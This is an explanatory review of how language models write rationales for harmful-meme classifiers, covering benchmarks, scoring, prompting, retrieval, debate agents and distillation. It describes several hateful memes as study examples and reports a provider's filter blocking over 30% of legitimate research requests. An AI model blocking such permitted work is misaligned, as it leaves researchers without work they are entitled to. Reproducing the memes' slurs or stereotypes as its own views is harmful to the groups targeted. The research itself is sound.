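# Model-written explanations of harmful memes: how they are made, and whether they improve classification

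## What is a meme rationale, and why is harm in memes hard to explain?

An internet meme is usually a picture with a short text on top of it, which people copy, alter and pass on. Most memes are jokes. Some attack women, Jews, migrants or other groups. Too many memes circulate for moderators to look at each one, so platforms rely on classifiers, programs that give each meme a label such as "harmful" or "harmless". A label alone gives a moderator no reason to agree or disagree with it. A rationale is a short text, written by a person or a model, that explains why a meme is or is not harmful. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write rationales in large numbers. Many of these models are multimodal, meaning they take both images and text as input.

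### Harm that neither half contains

The Hateful Memes dataset, which Facebook released in 2020, contains two memes with the same caption: "the latest and greatest. a truck that comes with a dishwasher!" The caption is a harmless joke about an appliance in one meme, but in the other, the "dishwasher" is a woman. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces them as an example of a counterfactual pair, which is two memes that differ only in the image or only in the text and have opposite correct labels. A classifier given only the caption has to label both memes the same way, so it gets one wrong.

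Facebook's researchers deliberately included such pairs in their dataset. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) give a milder example, in which "love the way you smell today" is a compliment over a photograph of roses and an insult over a photograph of a skunk. Whenever annotators judged a meme hateful, they looked for the smallest change to the picture or caption that would make it harmless, and the altered version was also added to the dataset. These pairs made the memes very difficult for the classifiers of the time. With the caption alone, a classifier labelled 62.8% of the test memes correctly, where guessing gives 50%. With the picture alone, accuracy was between 52% and 53%. The best classifier that combined the two reached 69.5%, compared with 84.7% for trained human annotators.

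Explaining a meme often requires knowledge that is in neither its picture nor its caption. Hee, Chong and Lee (2023), in *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes*, discuss a meme with a picture of a girl and a caption about an oven and a smell of gas. To understand it, the reader has to recognise Anne Frank and know how the Nazis murdered Jews in the Holocaust. Hee and colleagues did not expect even their human annotators to have all the knowledge they needed, so they ran each picture through a Google service that returns the names of people and places associated with it, and encouraged annotators to look up anything unfamiliar. Symbols also require background knowledge. For example, the reader has to know already that a rainbow-striped flag represents the LGBTQ+ movement.

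Stereotypes are harder to look up because they have no name or date to search for. One meme in the collection of Saha and colleagues shows a person eating with chopsticks, with the caption "strange food tastes". The insult depends on a prejudice about East Asian food that neither the picture nor the words state. Irony can also reverse a meme's message. *SemEval-2022 Task 5* (Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues, 2022), a report on a competition to detect misogynous memes, describes memes that do this by adding a detail to a stock phrase such as "back to the kitchen". Most of the competing systems labelled these memes misogynous.

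A model can also have every fact it needs and still miss the harm in a meme. Saha and colleagues gave a model a picture of a device with two $100 bills coming out of it, under the words "look like a million bucks". The model correctly described the device and the banknotes and explained the idiom, but it called the meme benign because it never connected the idiom to the printing of counterfeit money. A rationale has to explain that connection, not just accurately list what is in the picture and the caption.

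### Hateful and harmful

Researchers in this field use the words "hateful" and "harmful", which overlap in meaning but are not equivalent. Kiela and colleagues define hate speech as a direct or indirect attack on people because of a characteristic such as ethnicity, religion, sex, sexual orientation or disability. They count dehumanising comparisons, statements of inferiority, calls for exclusion, and mockery of hate crimes as attacks. An attack on a famous person is hate speech only if it targets a protected characteristic. An attack on a terrorist organisation is not hate speech, but equating the organisation with an ethnic group is.

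In *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets*, Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) define a harmful meme as one with the potential to harm an individual, an organisation, a community or society. They count defamation and damage to a public image as harm. Their definition covers all hateful memes and many that are not hateful. Their example is a meme that likens CNN, ABC and other American news media to China, suggesting that they practise censorship. It doesn't attack anyone's religion or race, but it may still damage the broadcasters.

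The difference matters for rationales because the same explanation can support opposite labels. "This meme makes a politician look incompetent" is a reason to label a meme harmful under the wider definition but not to label it hateful under the narrower one. People also need practice with the wider definition. In a trial run on 200 memes, Pramanick and colleagues' annotators had an average agreement of only 0.295 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the final round, after training, it was 0.695.

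### Three jobs for one kind of text

Rationales can be used as training data. A large model writes rationales for thousands of memes, and another model, often a smaller one, trains on them together with the labels. Gu, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled 43,223 memes for this purpose in *From Recognition to Reasoning*. Models drafted the reasoning, and human experts reviewed it. Success is measured by how well the trained model classifies memes that were not in its training data.

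A model can also use a rationale to reach its label. In explain-then-detect, the model writes a rationale first and then bases its label on it, whereas in direct detection it outputs only a label. Writing out the link between picture and caption is meant to make the label more accurate.

A rationale can also inform people. According to research cited in *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), moderators need to know the type of attack and the reason for a flag to work efficiently. Hee and colleagues also consider users, who might reconsider sharing a flagged meme after reading what is wrong with it. A rationale used this way succeeds if the reader understands the meme better or makes a better decision, which classification scores don't measure.

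A rationale that does one of the three jobs well may not do the others well. Mei and colleagues had access to the human-written rationales in HatReD, the dataset of Hee and colleagues, but left them out of the first stage of training because including them made performance worse. They attribute this to the texts being too unlike what the model itself would write. Rationales that people wrote for people were therefore poor training material, at least for that model and method.

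A rationale may also help a classifier but confuse a moderator, for example if it gets the joke wrong but correctly names the person in the picture. A label-conditioned rationale, written by a model that was told which label to argue for, may train a classifier well. But it isn't evidence that the model could have found the label by itself, and it doesn't describe how any decision was made. Saha and colleagues make the related point that when training rewards only the final label, any rationale that ends with the right label is rewarded, even one that ignores the picture.

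### Convincing and true to the model

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) distinguishes two properties of explanations that readers easily confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what produced the model's verdict.

Suppose a model labels the truck meme that shows the woman as harmful, and writes that the caption calls her a dishwasher and so reduces women to housework. The label is right, and a moderator would accept the explanation. But when someone swaps in the harmless picture and keeps the caption, the model still outputs "harmful". The word "dishwasher" appeared mostly in misogynous memes in its training data, and that word alone produced both labels. The woman made no difference, although the rationale depends on her. A faithful rationale would have been "the caption contains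 the word dishwasher", which would have given the moderator good reason to distrust the label.

The shortcut in this story is real. In the competition that Fersini and colleagues describe, 500 of the test memes were not misogynous, and at least three quarters of the 65 teams wrongly flagged 109 of those. Of the 109, 38% contained words or phrases common in misogynous memes, such as "kitchen" and "dishwasher". If a classifier of that kind is paired with a model that writes fluent rationales, its correct verdicts will come with good reasons that played no part in producing them.

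Agarwal and colleagues argue that developers' efforts to make explanations pleasant and persuasive may reduce their faithfulness. Their argument is about language models in general, and they did not measure this effect on memes. Faithfulness is harder to check than plausibility, which a reader can judge just by reading the explanation. To test faithfulness, someone has to alter the meme or the rationale and see whether the verdict changes.

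### The benchmarks

Six collections of memes supply most of the numbers in this field.

| Benchmark | Subject | Memes | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes (2020) | Several protected groups | 10,000 | Hateful or not |
| Harm-C (2021) | COVID-19 | 3,544 | Degree of harm, and its target |
| Harm-P (2021) | US politics | 3,552 | Degree of harm, and its target |
| MAMI (2022) | Misogyny | 11,000 | Misogynous or not, and the type of misogyny |
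| PrideMM (2024) | LGBTQ+ movement | 5,063 | Hate, target, stance and humour |
| MuPHI (2026) | Hate speech, physical harm, pornography, fraud | 1,630 | Harmful or benign |

Annotators built Hateful Memes by taking memes from public social media groups in the United States and recreating them with licensed stock photographs. Harm-C, first released as HarMeme, instead contains memes as people posted them. *MOMENTA* (Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) added Harm-P, which was collected the same way. About 35% of the memes in Harm-C and 49% of those in Harm-P are harmful. Half the memes in MAMI, the dataset from the misogyny competition, are misogynous. *MemeCLIP* (Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrideMM. The older datasets are still in use, and *MemeTAG* (2026) reports results for its new classifier on Hateful Memes, Harm-C and PrideMM.

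Saha and colleagues built MuPHI to address a problem with other datasets. Real memes often refer to the same politicians, events and television shows, so a model can score well by remembering those references. When it fails, nobody can tell whether it reasoned badly or did not know who was in the picture. The team began with 1,400 pairs of image descriptions and captions from an earlier project, which were harmless separately but harmful together. After discarding 111 descriptions that were too abstract to draw, they used an image generator to produce the pictures and added the captions separately, because the generator misspelled them. To make the harmless counterparts, a language model proposed friendlier captions, a person chose one that fitted, and the team placed it over the same picture. Two annotators reviewed every candidate and could send back any whose harm was ambiguous or depended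 on a particular culture. The final dataset contains 659 harmful memes and 971 benign ones.

MuPHI was meant to require no outside knowledge. It doesn't require readers to recognize names, events or old television shows, but it can still require them to know stereotypes. A reader unfamiliar with the prejudice behind the chopsticks meme would just see a person eating. The pictures are also synthetic, so a good score on MuPHI is evidence that a model can connect a picture to a caption, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle the memes people actually post.

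### Reading the scores

Most of the results come as macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100. The F1 of a class combines two kinds of error, false alarms and misses:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the "harmful" and "benign" classes. On the MuPHI test set, which has 48 harmful and 48 benign memes, Saha and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, correctly labelled 35 of the harmful memes and 43 of the benign ones. The "harmful" class therefore has 35 correct labels, 5 false alarms and 13 misses, so its F1 is 70/88, or 79.5%. The "benign" class has 43 correct labels, 13 false alarms and 5 misses, so its F1 is 86/104, or 82.7%. The macro-F1 is 81.1%.

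Now suppose a classifier answers "harmful" every time. It correctly identifies all 48 harmful memes but mislabels the 48 benign ones, so its F1 is 66.7 (96/144) for "harmful" and 0 for "benign". Its macro-F1 is therefore 33.3, although its accuracy is 50%. Random guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 50. The gap between accuracy and macro-F1 can be wider on unbalanced data. On the Harm-C test set, where 230 of 354 memes are harmless, a classifier that always answers "harmless" has an accuracy of 65% and a macro-F1 of 39.4.

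Scores on Hateful Memes are only as reliable as its labels, which are noisy. Trained annotators matched the official labels on only 84.7% of memes. In *Disentangling Hate in Online Memes*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2021) examined their classifier's errors and found that some looked like errors in the dataset. One meme that seemed to disparage Catholics and priests was labelled non-hateful. Another was labelled hateful, and they considered it obviously so, but it closely resembled memes labelled non-hateful.

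Gu and colleagues relabelled several collections under their own definition and changed 36.23% of the labels in Hateful Memes, 25.30% in MAMI and 36.54% in HarMeme. Their definition also covers vulgar content and material that stirs up social conflict, much of which the original annotators were not told to flag, so these figures are not error rates. GPT-5.5's macro-F1 of 71.7 on Hateful Memes, almost ten points below its score on MuPHI, is also hard to interpret. Some of the shortfall may come from obscure references, some from bad labels, and some from the question itself, since Saha and colleagues asked the model whether each meme was harmful and the answer key records whether it was hateful.

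Label noise of this kind damages rationales more than scores. If a test set contains a wrong label, a good classifier loses credit for one meme. But when a researcher asks a model to justify a wrong label, the model writes a fluent argument for the wrong conclusion, and the next classifier may be trained on that argument.

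## How does a language model get from a picture and a caption to a written reason?

Methods for generating explanations differ mainly in what they give the model besides the meme. Unless the model is given the correct label and only has to justify it, it has to find the harm before it can explain it. Researchers have tried many ways of helping with this, from a better-worded question to a database of rules about harm.

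### An accurate description that misses the point

The MuPHI meme that shows banknotes with the caption "look like a million bucks" is a good test case because the model that Saha and colleagues tried on it got so much right. The model's rationale had three parts. The image evidence described a black electronic device, labelled "BI5801", on a wooden surface, with two $100 bills partly inserted and coming out of it. The text evidence copied the caption correctly and explained that the idiom means looking valuable, impressive or rich. The third part labelled the meme benign, on the grounds that the idiom is positive and the picture shows a "neutral device handling currency", so the caption is only a humorous reference to the money.

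The description is accurate but vague, because "device" could mean either a bank's note counter or a printer. The explanation also misses the literal sense of "look like", which matters because counterfeit notes are meant to look like real money. Its reasons for ruling out harm cover only misinformation, stereotypes and negative associations, not fraud. MuPHI contains a similar meme, in which a printer produces banknotes under the words "make quick cash". Its human-edited rationale identifies counterfeiting, criticizes the casual way the meme presents it, and describes the damage to trust in the currency.

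Saha and colleagues found the same pattern in six open models when they had GPT-5.4-mini grade each rationale for their 96 test memes against a human-edited one. At least 87.5% of the rationales scored 2 or 3 out of 3 for describing the picture, and at least 87.5% did for describing the text. For explaining why the combination is harmful, 52.1% to 76.0% scored that high, depending on the model and the prompt.

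The team tested three prompt styles, none of which used retrieval, several agents or outside knowledge. The description of what those methods would add to the banknote meme is therefore an illustration rather than a test result.

### Captions for a model that cannot see

Early systems split the work between two models because most language models could not take images as input. A captioning model described the picture in a sentence or two. A text-only language model then wrote the rationale from that description and the meme's text. The language model supplied knowledge of idioms, slang and history that the captioning model lacked.

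The weakness of this route is that the captioning model selects which details to include before the meme has been interpreted. "An electronic device on a wooden table" is a reasonable caption for the banknote picture, but it omits the money, and the text-only model can't access the picture to find it. Even "a machine with two $100 bills" doesn't specify whether the notes are going in or coming out.

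Some recent systems still work this way, including U-CoT+ (2025), which Mei and colleagues describe as using a small multimodal model to convert the meme into text and a text-only model with 14 billion parameters to reason about it. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how well U-CoT+'s rationales match the picture. They used a language model to split each rationale into single visual claims and a verifier to check each claim against the image. Across four meme collections and two sizes of multimodal model, the verifier confirmed a smaller share of claims from U-CoT+ than from plain step-by-step prompting in all eight comparisons. With the smaller model on Harm-C, for example, it confirmed 63.9% of U-CoT+'s claims, compared with 73.3% for step-by-step prompting.

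Captioning may not be the only cause, because U-CoT+ also puts human guidelines in the prompt. But a text-only model that guesses at details missing from a description would produce this result. U-CoT+ was still at least as accurate as step-by-step prompting in every comparison, so its worse account of the picture did not lead to worse verdicts.

### Asking a multimodal model directly

A multimodal model takes the meme itself as input, so it can reason about the picture without a caption. The simplest prompt is an open question. In one test, *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asks the model whether the meme is hateful and, if so, how its image and text combine to express that. This prompt directs the model to the link between image and text only if it answers yes, so a model that sees nothing wrong with the banknote meme can answer "no" and stop.

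In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before giving a label. The label can then reflect details that come up in the reasoning, such as how odd it is for a machine on a wooden table to put out $100 bills. But the prompt adds no new information and doesn't specify what to consider, so the reasoning may just describe the background instead.

Decomposition adds such an instruction. Saha and colleagues told models to describe the picture and the text separately and then to reason about how they interact. The input is still only the meme, but the output now has a place for each half and a place for the connection. A model can fill that last place badly, though. The banknote rationale is laid out in much this way, and all it offers about the connection is that the text refers to the money. (Whether step-by-step prompting or decomposition makes verdicts more accurate is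 a separate question, with mixed evidence.)

Some newer systems let the model crop and enlarge parts of the picture before it writes. Enlarging the banknote device, for example, might show whether it prints money or counts it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested five such systems and found no consistent improvement in how well the rationales matched the picture. The models seldom used the tools, and when they did, they often cropped too large an area.

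### Telling the model what counts as harm

The banknote rationale covered stereotypes but not crime, so a written standard might have changed it. In U-CoT+, people provide such a standard by writing guidelines to steer the model's reasoning. General guidelines don't reveal the label, because they are the same for harmful and harmless memes.

The standard used can change how a meme is classified. Counterfeiting does not attack a protected group, so the banknote meme is not hateful under the Hateful Memes definition, but it could count as harmful under the wider definition used for Harm-C. A guideline that lists fraud, one of MuPHI's four categories, would apply more directly and would make the model more likely to check whether the money is fake.

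In an example from Saha and colleagues, GPT-5.5 recognised that a picture and its caption combined into something sexual, whether they asked it directly or used decomposition. In the decomposed answer, it still labelled the meme benign, only because it applied too narrow an idea of harm. A clear guideline could have corrected that error, but it could not help a model that fails to recognise a person or a symbol, because a definition of harm doesn't supply that knowledge.

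### Similar memes and past mistakes

LoReHM (2024), which Mei and colleagues describe as a reasoning agent with retrieval and reflection, works from a small number of labelled memes. Given a new meme, it finds similar ones and adds them to the prompt with the labels people gave them. The prompt doesn't include the new meme's own label. For the banknote meme, the "make quick cash" meme with its label "harmful" would be a strong hint. In reflection, the model reviews memes it got wrong and writes lessons for later ones. A useful lesson might be to check whether a friendly idiom makes light of a crime.

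Memes that look similar can also mislead. MuPHI's harmless memes use the same pictures as its harmful ones, so a search by appearance could match the banknote meme with a harmless one. In *SyRHM*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by searching for memes with similar meanings. A model lists the people, objects and symbols in each meme and writes a short description of the whole. The system converts the picture, list and description into vectors, strings of numbers that lie close together when the contents are alike. It then retrieves the three closest memes from a collection without labels and passes on only their lists and descriptions. On Harm-C, accuracy was 71.75% when the search used the lists and descriptions, and 67.80% when it used only the pictures.

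Retrieved material can end up in the rationale as if it were evidence about the new meme. In one of SyRHM's published examples, the new meme is a complaint that the Trump administration's COVID-19 test kits came a month too late. The system labels it "somewhat harmful", partly because the retrieved memes share an accusing tone and phrases such as "Trump Virus". A moderator reading the rationale quickly might think the new meme contained those words.

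### Several agents

MIND (2025) also retrieves unlabelled memes, then has several agents (models with their own instructions and roles) debate the verdict. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate system called ARCADE, which has a prosecutor, a defender and a judge. The prosecutor presumes the post is hateful and looks for links between visual symbols and the text. The defender presumes it is innocent and looks for a harmless reading, such as satire or documentation. If the prosecutor finds an obvious sign of hate, it makes one accusation and the defender replies once. Otherwise, the prosecutor searches for implicit hate, and if it finds any, the two argue over several rounds. The judge then receives the post and the whole debate, and writes the label and the explanation.

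A debate adds a second reading. A prosecutor instructed to expect the worst would be more likely to suggest that the machine in the banknote picture is printing fake money, though its instructions would have to be broader than ARCADE's, which cover only hate. The defender could reply that the machine is a note counter and the caption a pun, and the judge could compare the two readings. The prosecutor and defender each argue for a fixed side, but none of the three agents is told which side is right.

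ARCADE has a weakness with memes like this one. If the prosecutor finds no implicit hate, the system returns "non-hate" with a one-line explanation, and the defender and judge never take part. So if the prosecutor missed the counterfeiting, ARCADE would make the same error as a single model and give a shorter explanation.

Measurements of debate systems vary widely. Wang, Wei and colleagues report an accuracy of 41.53% for MIND on Harm-C, while Wang, Zhao and colleagues report 68.4% with the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In both studies, the base model scored about 67% without a debate. A gap that large must come mostly from how the teams set up MIND, so neither number is a good guide to debate in general.

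Debate also gives a model more opportunities to invent things. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran MIND with their larger base model, its rationales had a smaller share of supported visual facts than step-by-step rationales on all four collections. On Harm-C, the share was 55.6% for MIND and 69.1% for step-by-step rationales.

### Facts from a search

Some memes depend on facts that the model does not produce however long it argues. ProKDA, a system by Xu and colleagues, looks up such facts on Wikipedia. One agent reads the meme and writes one or two search queries. Another reads the results and answers three questions: what the text conveys, what the picture conveys, and how the two produce the overall meaning. For the banknote meme, a search for "counterfeit money" would supply the missing idea.

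But an agent needs a reason to search for counterfeiting. ProKDA helps both of its agents by giving them the correct label and the group under attack. Without the label, an agent might look up the idiom and find only that it means "to look very good". The agents' answers are used to train another model, which gets neither the label nor the group when it classifies new memes.

Xu and colleagues compared these texts with explanations that GPT-4o wrote directly from the meme and its human annotations. On 100 hateful memes, LLM judges chose the ProKDA text more than 80% of the time, both for informativeness and for agreement with human explanations. Human evaluators also tended to prefer it. Since both methods had the label, the result suggests that the searches and the three questions make an explanation richer, but it doesn't show whether they would help a model find harm without the label.

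### A graph of harm rules

Gu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *MemeLogos*, store knowledge about harm itself instead of encyclopaedia facts. They start with training memes that already have labels and written reasoning, and break each one down into six parts:

- the anchor, which is the visible object or words that carry the message
- the hidden meaning of the anchor
- the rhetorical device that connects the two
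- the target
- the consequence
- the verdict

They group memes that work in similar ways, split the groups by verdict, and have a model write a general rule for each resulting group. A rule for harmless memes must be based on at least three memes, but a rule for harmful ones can be based on fewer, so that the collection covers rare kinds of harm. The 2,541 rules form a knowledge graph, a network that links each rule to its parts, its examples, and similar rules with the opposite verdict.

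The model first interprets a new, unlabelled meme without seeing any rules, so that irrelevant ones cannot bias it. Next, it extracts the anchor, device, target and consequence, which the system uses to search the graph for up to three harmful and three harmless rules. The model then checks its first interpretation against these rules and writes the final rationale and label. In one published example, a meme jokes about sexual consent by comparing it to an ambulance's right of way. The model first interpreted it as a playful scene about breaking rules. After the search, it decided that a rule about humour that normalises non-consensual behaviour fitted the meme, and it rejected the other rules, which were mostly about everyday banter.

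For the banknote meme, a rule for harmful memes might describe jokes that present a crime as easy money, and a rule for harmless ones might describe jokes that take an idiom literally. The model would then have to decide which kind of joke this is, a question missing from the original rationale. The search still depends on the model's first guesses. If the model wrote that the meme had no target and no consequence, the search would probably return less relevant rules for harmful memes.

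The final check matters more than the rules. The base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was 73.24% accurate on MemeMind, the dataset that Gu, Hou and colleagues used, and the full system was 86.96% accurate. When they kept the opposing rules but replaced the two-stage reasoning with ordinary retrieval, accuracy fell to 64.55%, lower than with no rules at all. Relevant knowledge can evidently make a model less accurate if it has no procedure for deciding whether that knowledge applies.

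### Symbols as an intermediate step

After its search for similar memes, SyRHM has a language model translate everything into expressions that resemble formal logic. The input is the new meme's description, the retrieved descriptions and the dataset's definition of harm. The definition for Hateful Memes becomes:

Attack(x) ↔ Violent(x) ∨ Dehumanizing(x) ∨ Inferiority(x) ∨ Exclusion(x) ∨ Segregation(x) ∨ MockingHateCrime(x)

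In words, a meme is an attack if and only if at least one item on the right is true. The language model then writes a plan of checks, and a multimodal model carries them out on the original picture. The output is a numbered list of findings that ends in a verdict, so a reader can see which step introduced an error.

Working through the list means the model has to check for every kind of harm in the definition. On the banknote meme, every item above is false, so "not hateful" is the right answer under that definition. If the definition included fraud, the model would also have to check for fraud. But it could still answer no if the translation said only "device" and "banknotes", because checking the list can't recover an idea that the translation left out.

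Wang, Wei and colleagues removed the stages one at a time. Accuracy fell from 70.90% to 67.23% without the plan and to 68.36% without the translation, but only to 70.47% without the final step that reintroduces the picture. The process takes about a minute per meme on their hardware. They recommend it for a second look at difficult cases, after a faster filter has handled the rest.

### What goes wrong in the text

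Two annotators reviewed 330 of MuPHI's model-written rationales. The faults they found were mostly over-reading of social issues and invented details about people or their circumstances. Occasionally, a model had misread the caption or misidentified something in the picture. The models that wrote these rationales were given the labels, but models that aren't given them make similar mistakes.

Invented details are common even with simple prompts. In tests by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, the picture did not support between 19% and 31% of the visual facts in step-by-step rationales, depending on the model and the collection. The larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one on all four collections. These figures include errors by the automatic verifier. The models made more errors about attributes and relations between things than about basic visual facts. Inventing an ethnicity or religion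 is especially serious because it can make an ordinary insult look like an attack on a protected group.

A model can also read all the words correctly but attribute them to the wrong person. Wang, Wei and colleagues found this in memes that contain tweets, where their system mixed up the author, the quoted text and the people in the picture. Another meme showed the television host Steve Harvey, but the joke was about Biden, Trump and COVID-19. The system gave too much weight to Harvey because he was the person pictured.

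Systems built to catch these references still miss some. SyRHM sometimes takes "dishwasher" for an appliance when the word refers to a woman. ProKDA's trained model did not recognise "vegetable" as an insult to people with intellectual disabilities in a meme that shows them in a kitchen with the words "vegetable soup". Background information about disability might not have helped, because the model also did not detect the disability in the picture.

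Models can also make the opposite error and read harm into a harmless meme. One of MuPHI's harmless memes shows a person eating with chopsticks over the words "lunch break", and a model that associates chopsticks with racist jokes can easily write a paragraph about stereotypes. Among rationales with no errors about the picture, Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that models wrongly described benign memes as harmful more often than they missed the harm in harmful ones. The open models that Saha and colleagues tested with a direct question correctly labelled fewer than half of the benign memes.

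GPT-5.5 has the opposite tendency and misses many harmful memes. On MemeMind, Gu, Hou and colleagues found that 86.97% of the memes it flagged were harmful, but that it caught only 57.37% of all the harmful ones. Moderators can therefore expect more unfounded accusations from an open model and more explanations from GPT-5.5 that wrongly present a harmful meme as harmless.

### Refusals

Sometimes a request produces no rationale. Mei and colleagues left closed reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, out of their comparison because the provider's server blocked over 30% of their requests. *Harm or Humor* (2026), a benchmark of harmful jokes in several languages, distinguishes such blocks from refusals, in which the model writes that it will not answer. When a request is blocked, the provider's software returns an empty or error response before the user sees any output from the model.

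Newer models still block some requests, but blocks can be much rarer. In *Harm or Humor*, blocked or empty responses made up well under 1% of the closed models' results, and most came from Google's Gemini. Saha and colleagues mention no refusals by GPT-5.5 on MuPHI, and it cannot have refused more than 18 of the 96 test memes, because it labelled 78 correctly. But Saha and colleagues had already removed the most explicit sexual and violent images, which are the most likely to trigger a filter. A closed model won't necessarily block close to 30% of requests, but a moderation team would have to test its own model on its own material.

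How researchers count these cases also affects the scores. *Harm or Humor* treats a blocked response as the answer "harmful". This keeps difficult examples in the test, but a model can get credit for a correct label without explaining anything. Other teams, including Xu and colleagues, avoid the problem by leaving out closed models. As a result, much of the evidence about these methods comes from open models, many with only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

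## What does a classifier gain from rationales written by a larger model?

Running a very large language model on every post is expensive, so several research teams use a large model to write rationales and train a smaller one on labelled memes to classify them. In some of these systems, the smaller model is given rationales only during training. In others, it is also given one or more rationales about each new meme before labelling it.

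Having a large model write rationales for a smaller classifier made most sense in 2023, when few researchers could afford to fine-tune a model as large as ChatGPT. Many now fine-tune multimodal models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the scores from 2023 and 2024 are out of date. But systems published in 2026 still use the same designs, and the early experiments include some of the most informative tests of what the rationales add.

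### Mr.Harm: the reason first, then the label

*Beneath the Surface* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents Mr.Harm, an early system of this kind. A captioning model describes each training picture. ChatGPT then receives this description, the meme's text and the correct label, with a request for a short rationale that leads to the label without naming it. The student, the small model that learns from these rationales, is a version of the language model T5 with about 220 million parameters. It receives the meme's text along with features that an image encoder extracts from the picture, so it doesn't depend on the description given to ChatGPT.

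Training has two stages. In the first, the student learns to reproduce the rationale r from the picture I and the text T, by minimising

L_distill = CE(f(I, T), r)

In the second, it starts from the parameters it has reached and learns to output the correct label y:

L_infer = CE(f(I, T), y)

Here f is the student and CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student gives the correct next word a lower probability. The penalty is 0.11 if the student gave that word a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if it gave 0.5. At test time, the student receives only the picture and the text and outputs only a label, so anything it learned from ChatGPT must already be in its parameters.

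On Hateful Memes, Mr.Harm had a macro-F1 of 75.1, compared with 65.2 for MaskPrompt, the best earlier system in the comparison. It also led on Harm-C (85.4 to 82.8) and Harm-P (89.6 to 88.3). The ten-point lead on Hateful Memes is probably inflated. In accuracy, Mr.Harm led by only 75.4% to 73.0%. The test set has 250 memes of each class, so a single run with 73.0% accuracy can't have a macro-F1 below about 70.9. MaskPrompt's reported 65.2 is therefore hard to reconcile with its accuracy, unless the runs that were averaged differed greatly.

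The more useful comparison is with a version of Mr.Harm that skipped the first stage and learned only from labels. That version scored 73.4 on Hateful Memes, so the rationales added 1.7 points there, compared with 4.0 on Harm-C and 1.4 on Harm-P. In accuracy, the gains amount to about nine more correct labels out of 500 on Hateful Memes, ten out of 354 on Harm-C and five out of 355 on Harm-P.

Even these gains may not all come from reasoning. The first stage also gave the student ten extra passes through the training memes. The layers that combine the picture with the text start from random values, and training the student to write any relevant text, even a plain description, might have improved them.

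ChatGPT did much worse than its student, with a macro-F1 of 57.7 when Lin and colleagues asked it to label the Hateful Memes test set directly. Training on 8,500 labelled memes was enough for the student to score well above ChatGPT, even without rationales.

The student also had gaps in its knowledge that the rationales did not fill. For example, it classified a picture of Ku Klux Klan members on a beach as harmless because it did not recognise their clothing.

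### ExplainHM: two arguments and a trained judge

Much of the team behind Mr.Harm later built ExplainHM, which, unlike Mr.Harm, gives moderators an explanation to read. In *Towards Explainable Harmful Meme Detection through Multimodal Debate between Large Language Models*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024) used LLaVA, an open multimodal model with 13 billion parameters, to write two rationales for every meme. One prompt asks why the meme is harmless and the other asks why it is harmful. Neither prompt gives the correct answer, and there is no rebuttal. LLaVA then judges which rationale is more reasonable.

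The final decision belongs to a small trained judge, again a version of T5. It reads the meme's text and both rationales, with LLaVA's preferred one first, together with features of the picture, and outputs a label. The user sees the rationale that argued for that label. (This text existed before the judge decided anything, so it is not a record of the judge's reasoning.)

ExplainHM scored 86.4 on Harm-C, 90.7 on Harm-P and 75.4 on Hateful Memes. It beat Mr.Harm by about one point on the first two and by 0.3 points on Hateful Memes, but a platform has to run LLaVA three times on each new meme to use it.

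Lin and colleagues also trained judges that received fewer rationales or received them in a fixed order. The table gives the macro-F1 of each version.

| What the judge read besides the meme | Harm-C | Harm-P | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 81.4 | 88.2 | 73.4 |
| Only the "harmful" argument | 81.8 | 89.1 | 69.6 |
| Only the "harmless" argument | 84.8 | 88.7 | 72.3 |
| Only the argument LLaVA preferred | 84.8 | 89.4 | 73.2 |
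| Both, "harmless" first | 84.8 | 88.4 | 70.9 |
| Both, "harmful" first | 84.5 | 90.2 | 70.0 |
| Both, LLaVA's preferred argument first | 86.4 | 90.7 | 75.4 |

On Hateful Memes, five of the six versions with rationales did worse than the version without any. Only the full system, with both arguments in LLaVA's order of preference, did better. On the other two collections, every version with rationales beat the version without. But on Harm-C, the "harmless" argument alone did as well as both arguments in a fixed order, so adding the second argument helped only when LLaVA's preference determined the order.

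Placing LLaVA's preferred argument first raised the trained judge's macro-F1 from 70.9 to 75.4. This gain is surprisingly large because LLaVA's preference, when used as the verdict, was right on only 57% of the Hateful Memes test set, not much better than guessing. Lin and colleagues suggest that the judge learns where LLaVA tends to go wrong. That may be true, but they report averages over ten runs without showing how much the runs varied.

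Ten professional linguistic annotators rated explanations of 50 harmful memes from Hateful Memes on a scale from 1 to 5. ExplainHM's explanations, written by LLaVA, scored 4.05 for informativeness, 3.81 for soundness and 3.75 for persuasiveness. Human-written explanations from HatReD scored 2.64, 2.94 and 2.78, and scored clearly higher only on conciseness, with 4.30 against 3.25. Showing people both arguments also made their own labels more accurate.

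The comparison with human writers is uneven, though, because the human explanations averaged 14 words, which leaves little room for background, while LLaVA's averaged 125. Also, all 50 memes were harmful and the annotators rated arguments that the memes were harmful, so the ratings don't show how persuasive LLaVA is when it argues for the wrong label.

### What a label in the prompt does

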